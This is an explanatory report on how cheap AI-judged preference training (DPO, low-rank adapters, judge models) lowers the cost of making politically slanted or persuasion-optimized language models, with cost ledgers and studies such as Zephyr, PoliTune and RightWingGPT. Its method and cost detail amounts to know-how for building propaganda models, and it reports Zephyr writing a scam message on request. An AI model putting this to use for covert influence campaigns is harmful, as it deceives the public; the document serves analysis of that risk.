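# Cheap preference fine-tuning and the economics of persuasion-optimized models

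## Preference training, influence operations and the three costs

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. A judge looks at pairs of answers and picks the better one in each, and further training makes the model more likely to give answers like those picked. AI companies use this method to make chatbots helpful and polite, but it can train in other qualities too. If the judge always picks the answer that is kinder to one political party, the training will push the model towards that party.

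Until about 2022, paid people judged the model outputs used in preference training. Another language model can now do this for a small fraction of the price, so the method is affordable for groups that could never have hired raters, possibly including propagandists. How much the saving matters to a propagandist depends on the campaign's other costs.

### Training on text, then on judgements

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text, most of it from the web. This gives it a lot of knowledge but leaves it awkward to use. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how two models continued the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only this first stage of training, named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet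 gambling law and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which had been trained further, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

In some of that further training, the model sees questions with good answers and learns to imitate those answers word by word. Preference fine-tuning works on whole answers. It uses preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt with one marked as better, so the model learns what to avoid as well as what to imitate.

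Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the older procedure, which relies on human judges. Their team at OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote sample answers for the imitation stage and then ranked the model's own answers to about 33,000 prompts. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that estimates how much the contractors would have liked any given answer and expresses this as a score. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. The contractors preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the ordinary GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A small model trained on particular preferences can therefore satisfy them better than a far larger one. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that these were mostly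 the preferences of their contractors and researchers, not "human values" at large.

AI feedback replaces the contractors with a judge model. A statistical survey that shares Lambert's main title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes the change as replacing the probability that a person prefers one answer to another with the probability that a model does. The rest of the procedure can stay the same.

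Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, tested at Google whether AI judgements could replace human ones in preference training. Their judge model read a text and two candidate responses and gave the probability that each was better. Because the order of the candidates can affect the judgement, they ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. They then trained one model on these judgements and another on human ones, and asked people to compare each with a baseline that had no preference training. On summaries, people preferred the AI-judged model to the baseline 71% of the time and the human-judged model 73% of the time. On helpful dialogue, they did so 63% and 64% of the time. When people compared the two trained models directly, they chose each equally often. Even when the judge was no bigger than the model being trained, the trained model beat the baseline on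 summaries 68% of the time.

Lee and colleagues estimated that the AI judgements cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. The gap has since grown. Lambert puts the cost of a human judgement at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and that of a model judgement at less than a cent. At those prices, one judgement for each of OpenAI's 33,000 prompts would cost between $33,000 and $330,000 from humans and under $330 from a model.

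Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy but not very biased, while a model's are consistent and biased. A company building a general assistant has to worry about that bias because training will carry it into the product. The bias is less of a problem for someone who wants a biased model, as long as it favors the views they want to promote.

Zero-label training is preference fine-tuning without collecting new human judgements. Some versions also skip the reward model and train directly on the preference pairs. The term "zero-label" is a slight exaggeration, because the judge model itself learned from human data that someone else had already paid for.

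### Slanted models and persuasive ones

A slanted model favours a chosen viewpoint, whether or not it changes anyone's mind. In *Spinning Language Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) built an early one and warned of "propaganda-as-a-service". Their news summariser behaved normally unless an article mentioned a chosen name, in which case it wrote a positive summary. During training, a separate model scored how positive each summary was, and the summariser was adjusted to raise that score. This differs from training on preference pairs, but here too a model supplied the judgement. The method needed no existing flattering articles, so it would work for a politician nobody had yet written about. Across several tasks and kinds of slant, scores for the chosen slant rose by 20 to 30%, while the usual accuracy measures largely held up. Software produced the slant scores, so they are evidence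 that the text had the intended slant, but not of how readers would respond to it.

A persuasion-optimized model is instead trained to change people's stated opinions as much as possible, toward whichever side the user picks. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, described how someone might make one by adding click-through data, or some other proxy for influence, to the training signal. They thought advertising firms might develop the technique first, for commercial reasons. Researchers have since built such models and tested them on people. The choice of proxy matters a good deal because a model trained on clicks will get better at earning clicks, which may not change anyone's opinion. Goldstein and colleagues themselves call clicks and shares inadequate measures of social influence.

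Politically slanted models and persuasion-optimized models are different, though easy to confuse. A slanted model can be too dull to convince anyone, and a model can be optimized for persuasion without having a political slant.

An ordinary model will usually write one-sided text on request. Goldstein and colleagues cite experiments in which GPT-3 wrote slanted news articles with no special training, and one in which its propaganda was nearly as persuasive as articles from real covert campaigns. Any gain from special training should therefore be measured against an ordinary model that has been asked to argue a side. Goldstein and colleagues listed whether a purpose-built model would serve propagandists better than a generic one among their critical unknowns.

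### Influence operations and how far they spread

An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. Goldstein and colleagues define it by its use of concealment or deception, so the message may be true or false and the operator may be anyone, from a foreign ministry to a domestic politician's staff.

An influence operation can try to change minds, stir up people who already agree, or crowd an awkward story out of view. Jackson and Hendrix (2026) write that Russia's operations now rarely try to change what people believe, and instead try to change what they talk about. This is from their introduction to *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, an interview with two Clemson University researchers who track such campaigns. The researchers had followed fabricated stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, through social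 media and into Google searches. A model that argues unusually well is of limited use in that sort of campaign.

Since opinion change is so hard to observe from outside, investigators often measure spread instead. The common yardstick is the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, then at the research firm Graphika, devised in 2020. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* defines six categories:

| Category | How far the operation has spread |
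|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | Several communities on several social media platforms |
| Four | Beyond social media: mainstream media amplify it |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

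OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, very likely Russian, whose users generated social media posts to promote a supposed expert body called the International Burke Institute. Most posts drew few views, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a campaign of Chinese origin against American data centres. Investigators found no evidence that it spread meaningfully beyond the operation's own activity.

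As Brookings notes, an advantage of the scale is that analysts can apply it without measuring any change in the behaviour of the people targeted. This is also a weakness here, because an operation can reach a high category without changing anyone's mind. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* finds the scale appropriate for operations that seek virality but more limited for others. For example, an operation aimed at a few dozen officials could fully achieve its aim and still be rated Category One.

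### Open-weight and hosted models

OpenAI could ban those accounts because ChatGPT is a hosted model, which users can reach only through the provider's service, and the provider can see what they do and stop them. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot see or stop what they do.

The difference between open-weight and hosted models matters more for training than for writing. Anyone with an open-weight model can fine-tune it towards any viewpoint. Some providers of hosted models also sell fine-tuning, but they can inspect the job and refuse it. When Goldstein and colleagues surveyed the field in 2022, the largest fully downloadable model was two to three times smaller than the largest private ones, but they still expected that fine-tuning could make downloadable models perform remarkably well on particular tasks.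 They judged this feasible for any state and for many firms and wealthy individuals, though perhaps not for most individuals. Cheap AI feedback may make it feasible for more of them.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that operators may use different models at different points in their work, alongside older tools such as websites and social media accounts.

### What a campaign pays for

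The training cost is the cost of making the model. Goldstein and colleagues estimated that building a leading model from scratch in 2022 cost at least tens of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning an existing one was far cheaper. Zero-label training removes the cost of human judgements from fine-tuning, but computing time and technical skill are still needed. Using a judge model may also make a covert operation harder to expose, because it replaces hired people who could talk about the work. Russia's Internet Research Agency once engaged unwitting freelance journalists to write for its fake outlets, and the outlets came to light when some of those journalists looked into their employer.

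The production cost is the cost of making usable content with the model, and most of it is staff time. Goldstein and colleagues suppose that a person can write *H* posts an hour or check *R* machine-written drafts an hour, and that a share *p* of the drafts is usable. If running the model costs next to nothing, it saves money whenever *R*/*H* is greater than 1/*p*. If one draft in five is usable, for example, the person must be able to check more than five drafts in the time it takes to write one post. Special training can raise *p*, and going from one usable draft in five to two in five halves the cost of checking for each usable post. But if an ordinary prompted model already gives nine usable drafts in ten, training can save little on checking.

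Some operators copy existing articles, which is cheaper than using any model. OpenAI's investigators checked 36 articles on the Burke Institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

The distribution cost is what an operation spends to put its content in front of real people. It covers accounts that look genuine, followers, websites, and replacements for whatever the platforms take down. Language models reduce this cost slightly, because they can vary the wording of posts to evade detection systems that look for repeated text. Preference training has no obvious additional benefit here, and it does not supply an audience.

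Distribution is cheap in some places. Goldstein and colleagues describe a field experiment in which researchers sent more than 30,000 emails, half written by GPT-3 and half by students, to 7,132 American state legislators. On some topics the legislators answered GPT-3's emails as often as the students', and on others only slightly less often. Anyone can email a legislator or post on a government's public comment page, so the labour of writing may well have been the main obstacle there.

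The effect of zero-label training in each real case therefore depends on which cost it lowers and whether that cost was holding the actor back. Saving $300,000 by using a judge model could determine whether a student or a small firm trains a model at all. A state with a large propaganda staff could have paid that amount anyway, and if its posts go unread, the money would not have brought it readers. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) grants that generative AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

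## Zephyr: training on preferences without human labels

In October 2023, a team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, released Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight chatbot with 7 billion parameters. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, it outscored a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human feedback. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team trained its model in a few hours without collecting any human feedback.

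A year and a half earlier, a project like this would have needed paid raters, a separate reward model and an unstable training procedure. Researchers have since found ways to do without all three.

### Raters and a reward model

OpenAI used the older method in 2022 to make InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues had 40 contractors rank answers, showing a contractor four to nine answers to a prompt at once. A ranking of nine answers produced 36 preference pairs.

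The reward model learned from these pairs. Training adjusted its score for each answer, $r$, to make the following loss, a measure of how wrong the model is, as small as possible:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the contractor preferred and $y_l$ is the one the contractor rejected. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If the preferred answer scores one point higher, the predicted chance that a contractor would choose it is $\sigma(1)$, or 73%.

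The reward model correctly predicted the contractors' choices about 72% of the time, which is about as often as the contractors agreed with one another (73%).

For the reinforcement learning, the language model wrote answers to another 31,000 prompts. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the original model, because a reward model is reliable only on answers like those it was trained on. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes this procedure as complex and often unstable. It involves training several models and having the language model write new answers throughout.

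### Written principles and a judge model

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic stopped using human raters to judge harmlessness, but not other qualities. They started with a model that human feedback had made helpful, even to people with bad intentions. They had it criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers, then fine-tuned a model on the rewritten versions.

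They then collected AI feedback by giving a judge model a conversation, two possible answers and one of 16 written principles, drawn at random. One principle was to choose the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. They used the model's probabilities for the two answers as the label. They collected 182,831 comparisons this way, trained a reward model on them and finished with reinforcement learning, much as OpenAI had. Crowdworkers rated the result more harmless than models trained on human labels for harmlessness.

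This method also makes it cheap to change the goal. Anthropic's earlier crowdworkers had favoured evasive answers to awkward questions, but the team later wanted a model that would explain its objections. The old labels still rewarded evasion, and correcting them would have meant paying people again. With a judge model, the team could instead edit the principles the judge applied. When the new model was preachy, they rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction, and its behaviour seemed to improve.

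Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that using a judge model to compare two summaries of a post cost $0.06 at GPT-4's prices, while Google's annotation service charged about $0.67 for a person to do it. The model judged each pair twice, each time reading 830 tokens (words or parts of words) and writing 61 tokens of reasoning. The person read the same post and summaries, 304 words in all. The estimate leaves out the cost of training raters and setting up the judge model.

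Both trained models wrote longer summaries than the baseline, which raised their win rates. Adjusting for length lowers the win rate from 71% to 59% for the model trained on AI judgments and from 73% to 61% for the model trained on human judgments.

### Direct preference optimization

Constitutional AI kept the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without both.

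Rafailov and colleagues began with a known result about the older method. Suppose the aim is to earn as much reward as possible, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The best possible model then has the form below, which leaves out the prompt because it stays the same throughout:

$$p_{\text{best}}(y) = p_{\text{start}}(y) \times \frac{e^{\,r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

The term $p_{\text{start}}(y)$ is the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$, and $p_{\text{best}}(y)$ is the same probability for the ideal model. The factor between them grows with the reward. $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so a large $\beta$ keeps the ideal model close to it. $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Calculating it takes a huge amount of computation because it requires summing over every possible answer.

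The same formula can be solved for the reward:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{best}}(y)}{p_{\text{start}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

The reward model's loss, given earlier, depends only on the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. $Z$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. What remains is an implied reward, $s$, that depends only on the probabilities the two models give. DPO puts the model in training in the place of the ideal one. Its loss is the average, over all the preference pairs, of this quantity:

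$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big), \qquad \text{where } s(y) = \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{train}}(y)}{p_{\text{start}}(y)}$$

- $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the preferred and the rejected answer, as before.
- $s(y)$ is the implied reward of an answer $y$.
- $p_{\text{train}}(y)$ is the probability that the model in training gives that answer to the prompt.
- $p_{\text{start}}(y)$ is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model from before this stage.
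- $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift. Tunstall and colleagues set it to 0.1.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function again.

An example from Zephyr's paper can serve as a preference pair. When asked how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting, Zephyr answered "Zero", while a version without preference training answered that no specific number had been determined. Suppose a judge model ranks "Zero" higher. The figures below are invented. They are natural logarithms of probabilities, because the probability of any exact answer is tiny.

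| Answer | Log-probability before DPO | Log-probability after some DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Zero" (preferred) | −40 | −38 | +2 |
| "No specific number" (rejected) | −38 | −41 | −3 |

The gap between the two changes is 2 − (−3) = 5. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives 0.5, and $\sigma(0.5)$ is 0.62, so the loss is −log 0.62, or 0.47. Before training, both changes were zero, so the loss was −log 0.5, or 0.69. "Zero" is now about seven times as likely as it was before training, and the rejected answer is about twenty times less likely. This is enough to reverse the model's initial preference for the wrong answer.

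DPO also gives each pair less weight as the model gets better at ranking its two answers. In this example, the weight falls from 0.50 to 0.38. Rafailov and colleagues found that a model can degenerate without this weighting.

DPO needs no separate reward model because it calculates the score from two probabilities that training requires anyway. In the example, "Zero" has an implied reward of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and the other answer has −0.3. The preference pairs can also come from a fixed file, so the model does not have to generate text during training. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the older methods.

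### Low-rank adapters

DPO by itself still adjusts billions of parameters. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) had already introduced a way to adjust far fewer. Most of a language model's parameters are in matrices, large grids of numbers, and ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in them. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a matrix $W$ unchanged and learns a correction to add to it, the product of two thin matrices $B$ and $A$. The model then uses $W + BA$.

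GPT-3 has matrices with 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or about 151 million numbers each. If $B$ has four columns and $A$ has four rows, the two together hold about 98,000 numbers. Four is then the "rank" of the correction. A low rank limits what the correction can express, but Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two was enough for the tasks they tried.

Training software stores several extra numbers for every parameter it adjusts, so adjusting fewer parameters saves a lot of memory. For GPT-3, the memory needed fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and training ran about 25% faster. The saving is limited because the model itself still has to be in memory.

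The adapter, the file that holds the corrections, took up only 35 megabytes. Storing a hundred differently trained versions of GPT-3 would take about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. Someone who wants a separate version for each of many audiences can therefore keep them all for little more than the price of storing one full copy.

Tunstall and colleagues did not use adapters for Zephyr, though they expected similar results with them. Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, found that adapters worked as well as full fine-tuning for reward models based on GPT-2. GPT-2 is a very small and old model, so this is only modest support for that expectation.

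### How Zephyr was trained and how well it did

Zephyr was built from Mistral 7B, an open-weight model that could continue a text but had not learned to hold a conversation. The team first trained it on UltraChat, a collection of 1.47 million dialogues written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The resulting model made capitalization errors and sometimes replied that it had no personal experiences, even when asked how to clean a car. The team then corrected the capitalization in the data, filtered out unhelpful replies and kept about 200,000 dialogues.

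The preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with 64,000 prompts. Four models had answered each prompt, and GPT-4 had scored the answers for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Tunstall and colleagues took the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three, because always using the worst answer would have made the choice too easy. Since the scores were already public, they did not have to pay for AI judgements.

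GPT-4's scores help predict which answers people prefer. *UltraFeedback* (2023) trained a reward model on the scores alone and tested it on human preferences. The model picked the answer people had chosen about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It beat earlier open reward models by more than six percentage points on average.

Each of the Zephyr team's training runs took two to four hours on 16 Nvidia A100 GPUs, or 32 to 64 GPU-hours. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median rent of $1.60 per GPU-hour in November 2026 for a group of GPUs that includes the A100. At that price, a run would cost about $50 to $100.

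Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, against 6.86 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 8.99 for GPT-4. It was much weaker at maths and coding than at most other subjects. The team also tested shorter versions of the training to find out which parts mattered:

| Training given to Mistral 7B | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|
| DPO alone | 4.76 |
| Dialogues alone | 6.64 |
| Dialogues, then imitation of the top-rated answers | 6.19 |
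| Dialogues, then DPO | 7.00 |

DPO alone failed because the model never learned the format of a conversation, so it would answer a question and then keep producing formatting markers. Training it to imitate the best answers did not help either, so the gain seems to have come from the contrast between good answers and worse ones. Two more passes through the preference pairs accounted for the rest of Zephyr's score.

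A serious weakness of these scores is that GPT-4 graded both the training data and the test. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 is biased towards long answers and towards models trained on its own output. Zephyr certainly learned to produce answers that GPT-4 rates highly, but the study included no comparisons by human evaluators. The experiment by Lee and colleagues did, so it is better evidence that AI feedback produces answers people like. Zephyr's main contribution was to show how little the training could cost.

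The team trained Zephyr to be helpful and did not address safety. When they asked it for a scam text message, it wrote one and added a note that the message was for educational purposes.

### What has changed since 2023

Mistral 7B, Llama 2 and GPT-4 are several generations out of date, so anyone repeating the work in late 2026 would start with a better model and a better judge. Judge models are also used differently now. Lee and colleagues had already tried having a judge score answers during reinforcement learning, without a separate reward model. In 60% of comparisons, people preferred the resulting summaries to those from a version that used a reward model and a judge of the same size.

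Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how AI feedback has since spread from preference pairs to testing models and to rubric-based rewards, in which a judge model scores an answer against a list of criteria. The statistical survey of the same name covers verifiable rewards, which come from an outside check, such as whether a sum is correct. It also cites 2026 work on combining plentiful but biased AI labels with a small number of good human ones.

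Verifiable rewards suit maths and code, but no program can verify that an article is kind to a politician or likely to persuade a reader. Training for those qualities still depends on the judgement of a person or a model.

### A cost ledger for 10,000 pairs

The cost of a project like Zephyr's comes to

**cost with AI feedback = *N* × (2*g* + *j*) + *H* × *p***

where *N* is the number of preference pairs, *g* the cost of generating one answer, *j* the cost of one AI judgement, *H* the number of GPU-hours for training and *p* the rent for one GPU-hour. Human labels would cost *N* × *h*, where *h* is the price of one human judgement. A project with human raters also has to generate answers and rent GPUs, so *j* and *h* account for the whole difference between the two.

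The table applies this to 10,000 pairs and an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters that can already hold a conversation.

| Item | Quantity | Price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating 20,000 answers | 2 GPU-hours | $2.95 an hour | $6 |
| AI judgements | 10,000 | under $0.01 each | under $100 |
| Training | 10 GPU-hours | $2.95 an hour | $30 |
| **Total with AI feedback** | | | **under $136** |
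| **Human judgements alone** | 10,000 | $1 to $10 each | **$10,000 to $100,000** |

The GPU price is for Nvidia's H100 on 28 November 2026, from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The prices of judgements are Lambert's, from 2025. The two hours for generating answers are an assumption that allows for a fairly slow set-up. The ten hours of training are scaled down from Zephyr's longest runs, which used up to 64 GPU-hours for 64,000 pairs. Ten hours is probably too long, since an H100 is faster than an A100 and low-rank adapters would save more time.

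The conclusion doesn't depend on these prices being exact. If each AI judgement still cost $0.06, as it did in 2023, the total would be about $640. Using the median advertised rent for an H100 in mid-October, which was $3.53 an hour according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), adds $7. Training on preferences became cheap because AI judgements did, even though GPU time became more expensive. H100 rents had risen 40% by the spring of 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

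The ledger leaves out skilled staff. Somebody has to choose the prompts, write the judge model's instructions and notice when the results are bad, and two hours of an engineer's time at $70 an hour would cost more than everything in the ledger. The total also holds only if the first run works. The Zephyr team had to clean its dialogues and retrain, and it tried many combinations of settings before choosing one. Ten training runs on the same pairs would cost about $300 in GPU time, and ten runs that each needed new pairs would cost up to $1,360.

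Evaluation may be the largest cost missing from the ledger. Lee and colleagues had three people rank the answers in each of about 2,000 test cases, or about 6,000 rankings in all. At a dollar each, those would cost more than forty times as much as the model in the ledger. A judge model could do the evaluation for very little, as GPT-4 did for Zephyr, but the developer would not know whether people agreed with the judge.

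### The human data behind "zero-label" training

Bai and colleagues still used some human labels in training. They trained their reward model on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness as well as 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness, and they started with a model that had already been trained on human feedback. They expected that they could do without the human helpfulness labels too, but they did not try.

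Zephyr's team collected no human labels, but human judgements still influenced the model indirectly, because OpenAI had used human feedback to train both GPT-3.5 Turbo, which wrote the dialogues, and GPT-4, which scored the answers.

Human data can pass on its faults in the same way. Williams analysed a public set of human preferences collected by Anthropic and found signs that people tended to choose the more sycophantic answer. A judge model trained on choices like these may reward flattery without being told to.

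The human data also affects which qualities a judge model can recognise. Companies have paid for many labels on whether an answer is helpful or harmless, and judge models assess both qualities well. Far fewer labels record whether an answer changed the reader's mind, so a model that judges helpfulness well may still judge persuasiveness poorly.

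## PoliTune: giving a small model a political slant

A model can recognise political slant more easily than persuasiveness, because slant is visible in the text, while persuasiveness depends on the reader. A model can also write slanted text on request. *PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024) relied on both abilities to give two small open-weight models a left-wing or right-wing slant, using preference pairs that a larger model had written.

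### Making the pairs

The team, from Brown University and the University of Michigan, started with social media posts. They used Truth Social, a platform with a conservative audience, for the right and Democratic-leaning Reddit forums for the left. Llama 3 70B, the larger model, filtered out posts that were low quality or didn't fit the ideology. It then wrote a question for each remaining post and two answers, a preferred one in line with the chosen ideology and a rejected one against it.

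Unlike Zephyr's pairs, PoliTune's needed no separate judging step. Llama wrote each answer for a particular side, so the label was known in advance. The sets were small, with 2,800 pairs for the right and 2,300 for the left.

Training on pairs like these can have effects their maker didn't intend. In one published example, the question is how to make sure sources on geopolitical history are credible. The preferred answer relies on conservative think tanks, Fox News and Breitbart. The rejected answer recommends cross-checking several news outlets, academic journals and fact-checking sites. Training on this pair pushes the model towards conservative outlets and also away from cross-checking.

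Agiza and colleagues used DPO to train low-rank adapters for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on a single GPU. At late-2026 GPU rental prices, a run with 2,800 pairs would cost about $23. This estimate assumes that the 70-billion-parameter model uses nine times as much compute per answer as an 8-billion-parameter model, and it excludes the cost of filtering the posts.

### How far the models moved

During training, the team repeatedly asked each model about its ideology, the Republican Party, Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders. GPT-4 scored the answers from 0 (strongly left) to 20 (strongly right). The team also gave the models the Political Compass test, an online questionnaire that places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from authoritarian to libertarian.

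On both measures, the models moved in the intended direction, with Llama moving left or right depending on the pairs and Mistral moving right. The paper shows this in charts, some with scores close to 20, but gives no figure for the average shift. The GPT-4 score is also based on only four different questions, two of them about famous politicians. The results are good evidence that the method works, but they give little indication of how large the effect would be on other questions.

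Training on the pairs also seems to have improved the writing. A version of Llama trained to imitate the social media posts answered in short, lower-case fragments, while the version trained on pairs wrote full paragraphs with reasons. Better writing could be more useful to a propagandist than a stronger slant, because more of the drafts would be usable. But the model may have written better simply because it learned from Llama 70B's prose instead of social media posts.

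### RightWingGPT and its $300 budget

A year earlier, the New Zealand researcher David Rozado had made a partisan model almost as cheaply. In *Danger in the Machine*, Rozado (2023) found that ChatGPT's answers were left of centre on 14 of 15 political questionnaires, and he wanted to show that a similar model could be made to lean right. He curated 354 right-leaning answers to questionnaire items and 224 longer answers by hand, and had an OpenAI model reword the questions to enlarge the set. He then used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train a model from the GPT-3.5 family to imitate the answers.

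RightWingGPT scored right of centre on questionnaires not used in its training. Computing for all the trials, training and testing cost less than $300.

That figure doesn't include the labour of curating 578 answers. In PoliTune, Llama did the equivalent work for a few dollars, so the larger saving over RightWingGPT was probably in labour. Unlike PoliTune, RightWingGPT also depended on a hosted service.

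Rozado's *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) describes a later version of RightWingGPT and a left-wing counterpart. RightWingGPT was trained on about 32,000 passages from conservative magazines, books and model-written answers. Training the two models cost about $2,000, according to the University of Notre Dame's *How Chatbots became Political*. Much of that text may have been unnecessary, since *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) found that as few as 100 question-and-answer pairs could shift a model's views.

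### Turning a reward towards one side

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) produced political slants by adjusting a reward. They wanted a general way to change one aspect of a model's behaviour without disturbing the rest, and politics was one of their tests.

They began with the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, a long document on how the models should behave. With Claude's help they turned it into 329 criteria, of which they used 89. A judge model scored each candidate answer on every criterion, and the reward was a weighted sum of the scores. One criterion measured how fully an answer developed conservative arguments and another did the same for liberal arguments. To create a slant, the team changed only the weights on these two:

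$$r' = r + k\,(c - l)$$

Here $r$ is the original reward, $c$ and $l$ are the scores for conservative and liberal argument, and $k$ sets the strength and direction of the slant. Suppose a balanced answer has an original reward of 3 and scores 2 on both criteria, while a one-sided conservative answer has an original reward of 2 and scores 3 for conservative argument and 0 for liberal. When $k$ is 0, the balanced answer has the higher reward, 3 to 2. When $k$ is 0.5, its reward is still 3, but the conservative answer's reward rises to 3.5.

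For each of 1,000 political questions, the team picked the candidate answer with the highest adjusted reward and trained the model to imitate it. They did this with Gemma 3, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, three open-weight models of 12 to 20 billion parameters. Then they tested each model on 200 new questions from the 18 topic areas used in training and 200 from seven areas they had held back, including abortion, guns and race. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether liberal or conservative Americans would like each answer more, on a scale from −3 (liberal) to +3 (conservative).

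All three models became more conservative as $k$ rose, including on topics they had not trained on. The trained versions covered about as wide a range as the existing models the paper compared them with, and Gemma and Qwen reached or passed both ends of that range. This comparison is a more useful measure of the shift than PoliTune's, though the conservative end of the existing models' range may not be very far right, since most of the 24 chatbots Rozado tested for his 2024 paper leaned left.

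The side effects were small. Changing the slant had little effect on how harmful the answers were, and scores on a general knowledge test stayed broadly stable. On an instruction-following test, Gemma mostly did better than before training and the other two did worse. When the team also increased the reward for helpfulness, some of the most conservative models became more liberal, especially Gemma. The team trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

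The method needs a lot of scoring at the start. Gemma alone produced about 2.35 million scores across all the paper's experiments. But the scores can be reused, so each additional slant needs only a new pair of weights and another training run. That would suit a firm with several clients who want different views.

### What the scores predict

A questionnaire that forces a model to agree or disagree, and counts only that answer, can misrepresent what the model would write. One of PoliTune's models strongly agreed that controlling inflation matters more than controlling unemployment, a view usually associated with the right. It then defended the view in left-wing language, talking about an equitable economy and people left behind by stagnant wages.

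Some critics go further and compare questionnaire results for language models to a spinning arrow. Rozado rejects the comparison because scores typically varied by only about 8% when he repeated a test. He accepts that forced choices are a limitation and recommends studying longer answers. His results also depended on the questionnaire, since most chatbots came out centrist on one of his 11 tests. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, cites research in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums.

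In a conversation, a model's answer can also depend on the user's politics. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI assistants, in which the user revealed a political identity during small talk before asking a question. On abortion, GPT took each user's side, Gemma refused to take a position with anyone, and Grok accommodated only conservatives. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six took the same position with every user. None of these assistants had been deliberately slanted. Still, the PoliTune and reward-adjustment teams asked their models each question in isolation, so the scores may be different in a conversation with a user who disagrees.

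The held-back topics in the reward experiment are better evidence that a slant carries over to new topics, and a second study found the same effect. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 200 dry, factually defensible answers about economics. Right-leaning answers moved the model to the right on criminal justice and the environment, and even affected what it said about food and holidays. Left-leaning answers had the opposite effect. Gemma 3 moved about a fifth as far as GPT-4.1 to the right and half as far to the left.

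The slant can spread to topics its maker didn't intend. When Graham and colleagues asked their right-leaning economics model neutral questions about social groups, 28% of its answers contained extreme views, compared with none of the original model's. A campaign that wanted to sound respectable would need people to check for this, which would raise the production cost.

None of these studies tested whether the slanted text changed anyone's mind. Rozado let a few people talk to RightWingGPT, and they agreed that it leaned right. GPT-5.6 Luna predicted which side would like an answer, but people often like an answer because they already agree with it. A model could therefore score well by pleasing one side's supporters, even if it alienated everyone else.

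### Getting the slant from a prompt

Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested how well a prompt alone can give a model a political persona. The study used four small models that can run on a user's own hardware and eight personas ranging from far left to far right. Each prompt briefly described a persona's ideology, tone and writing style.

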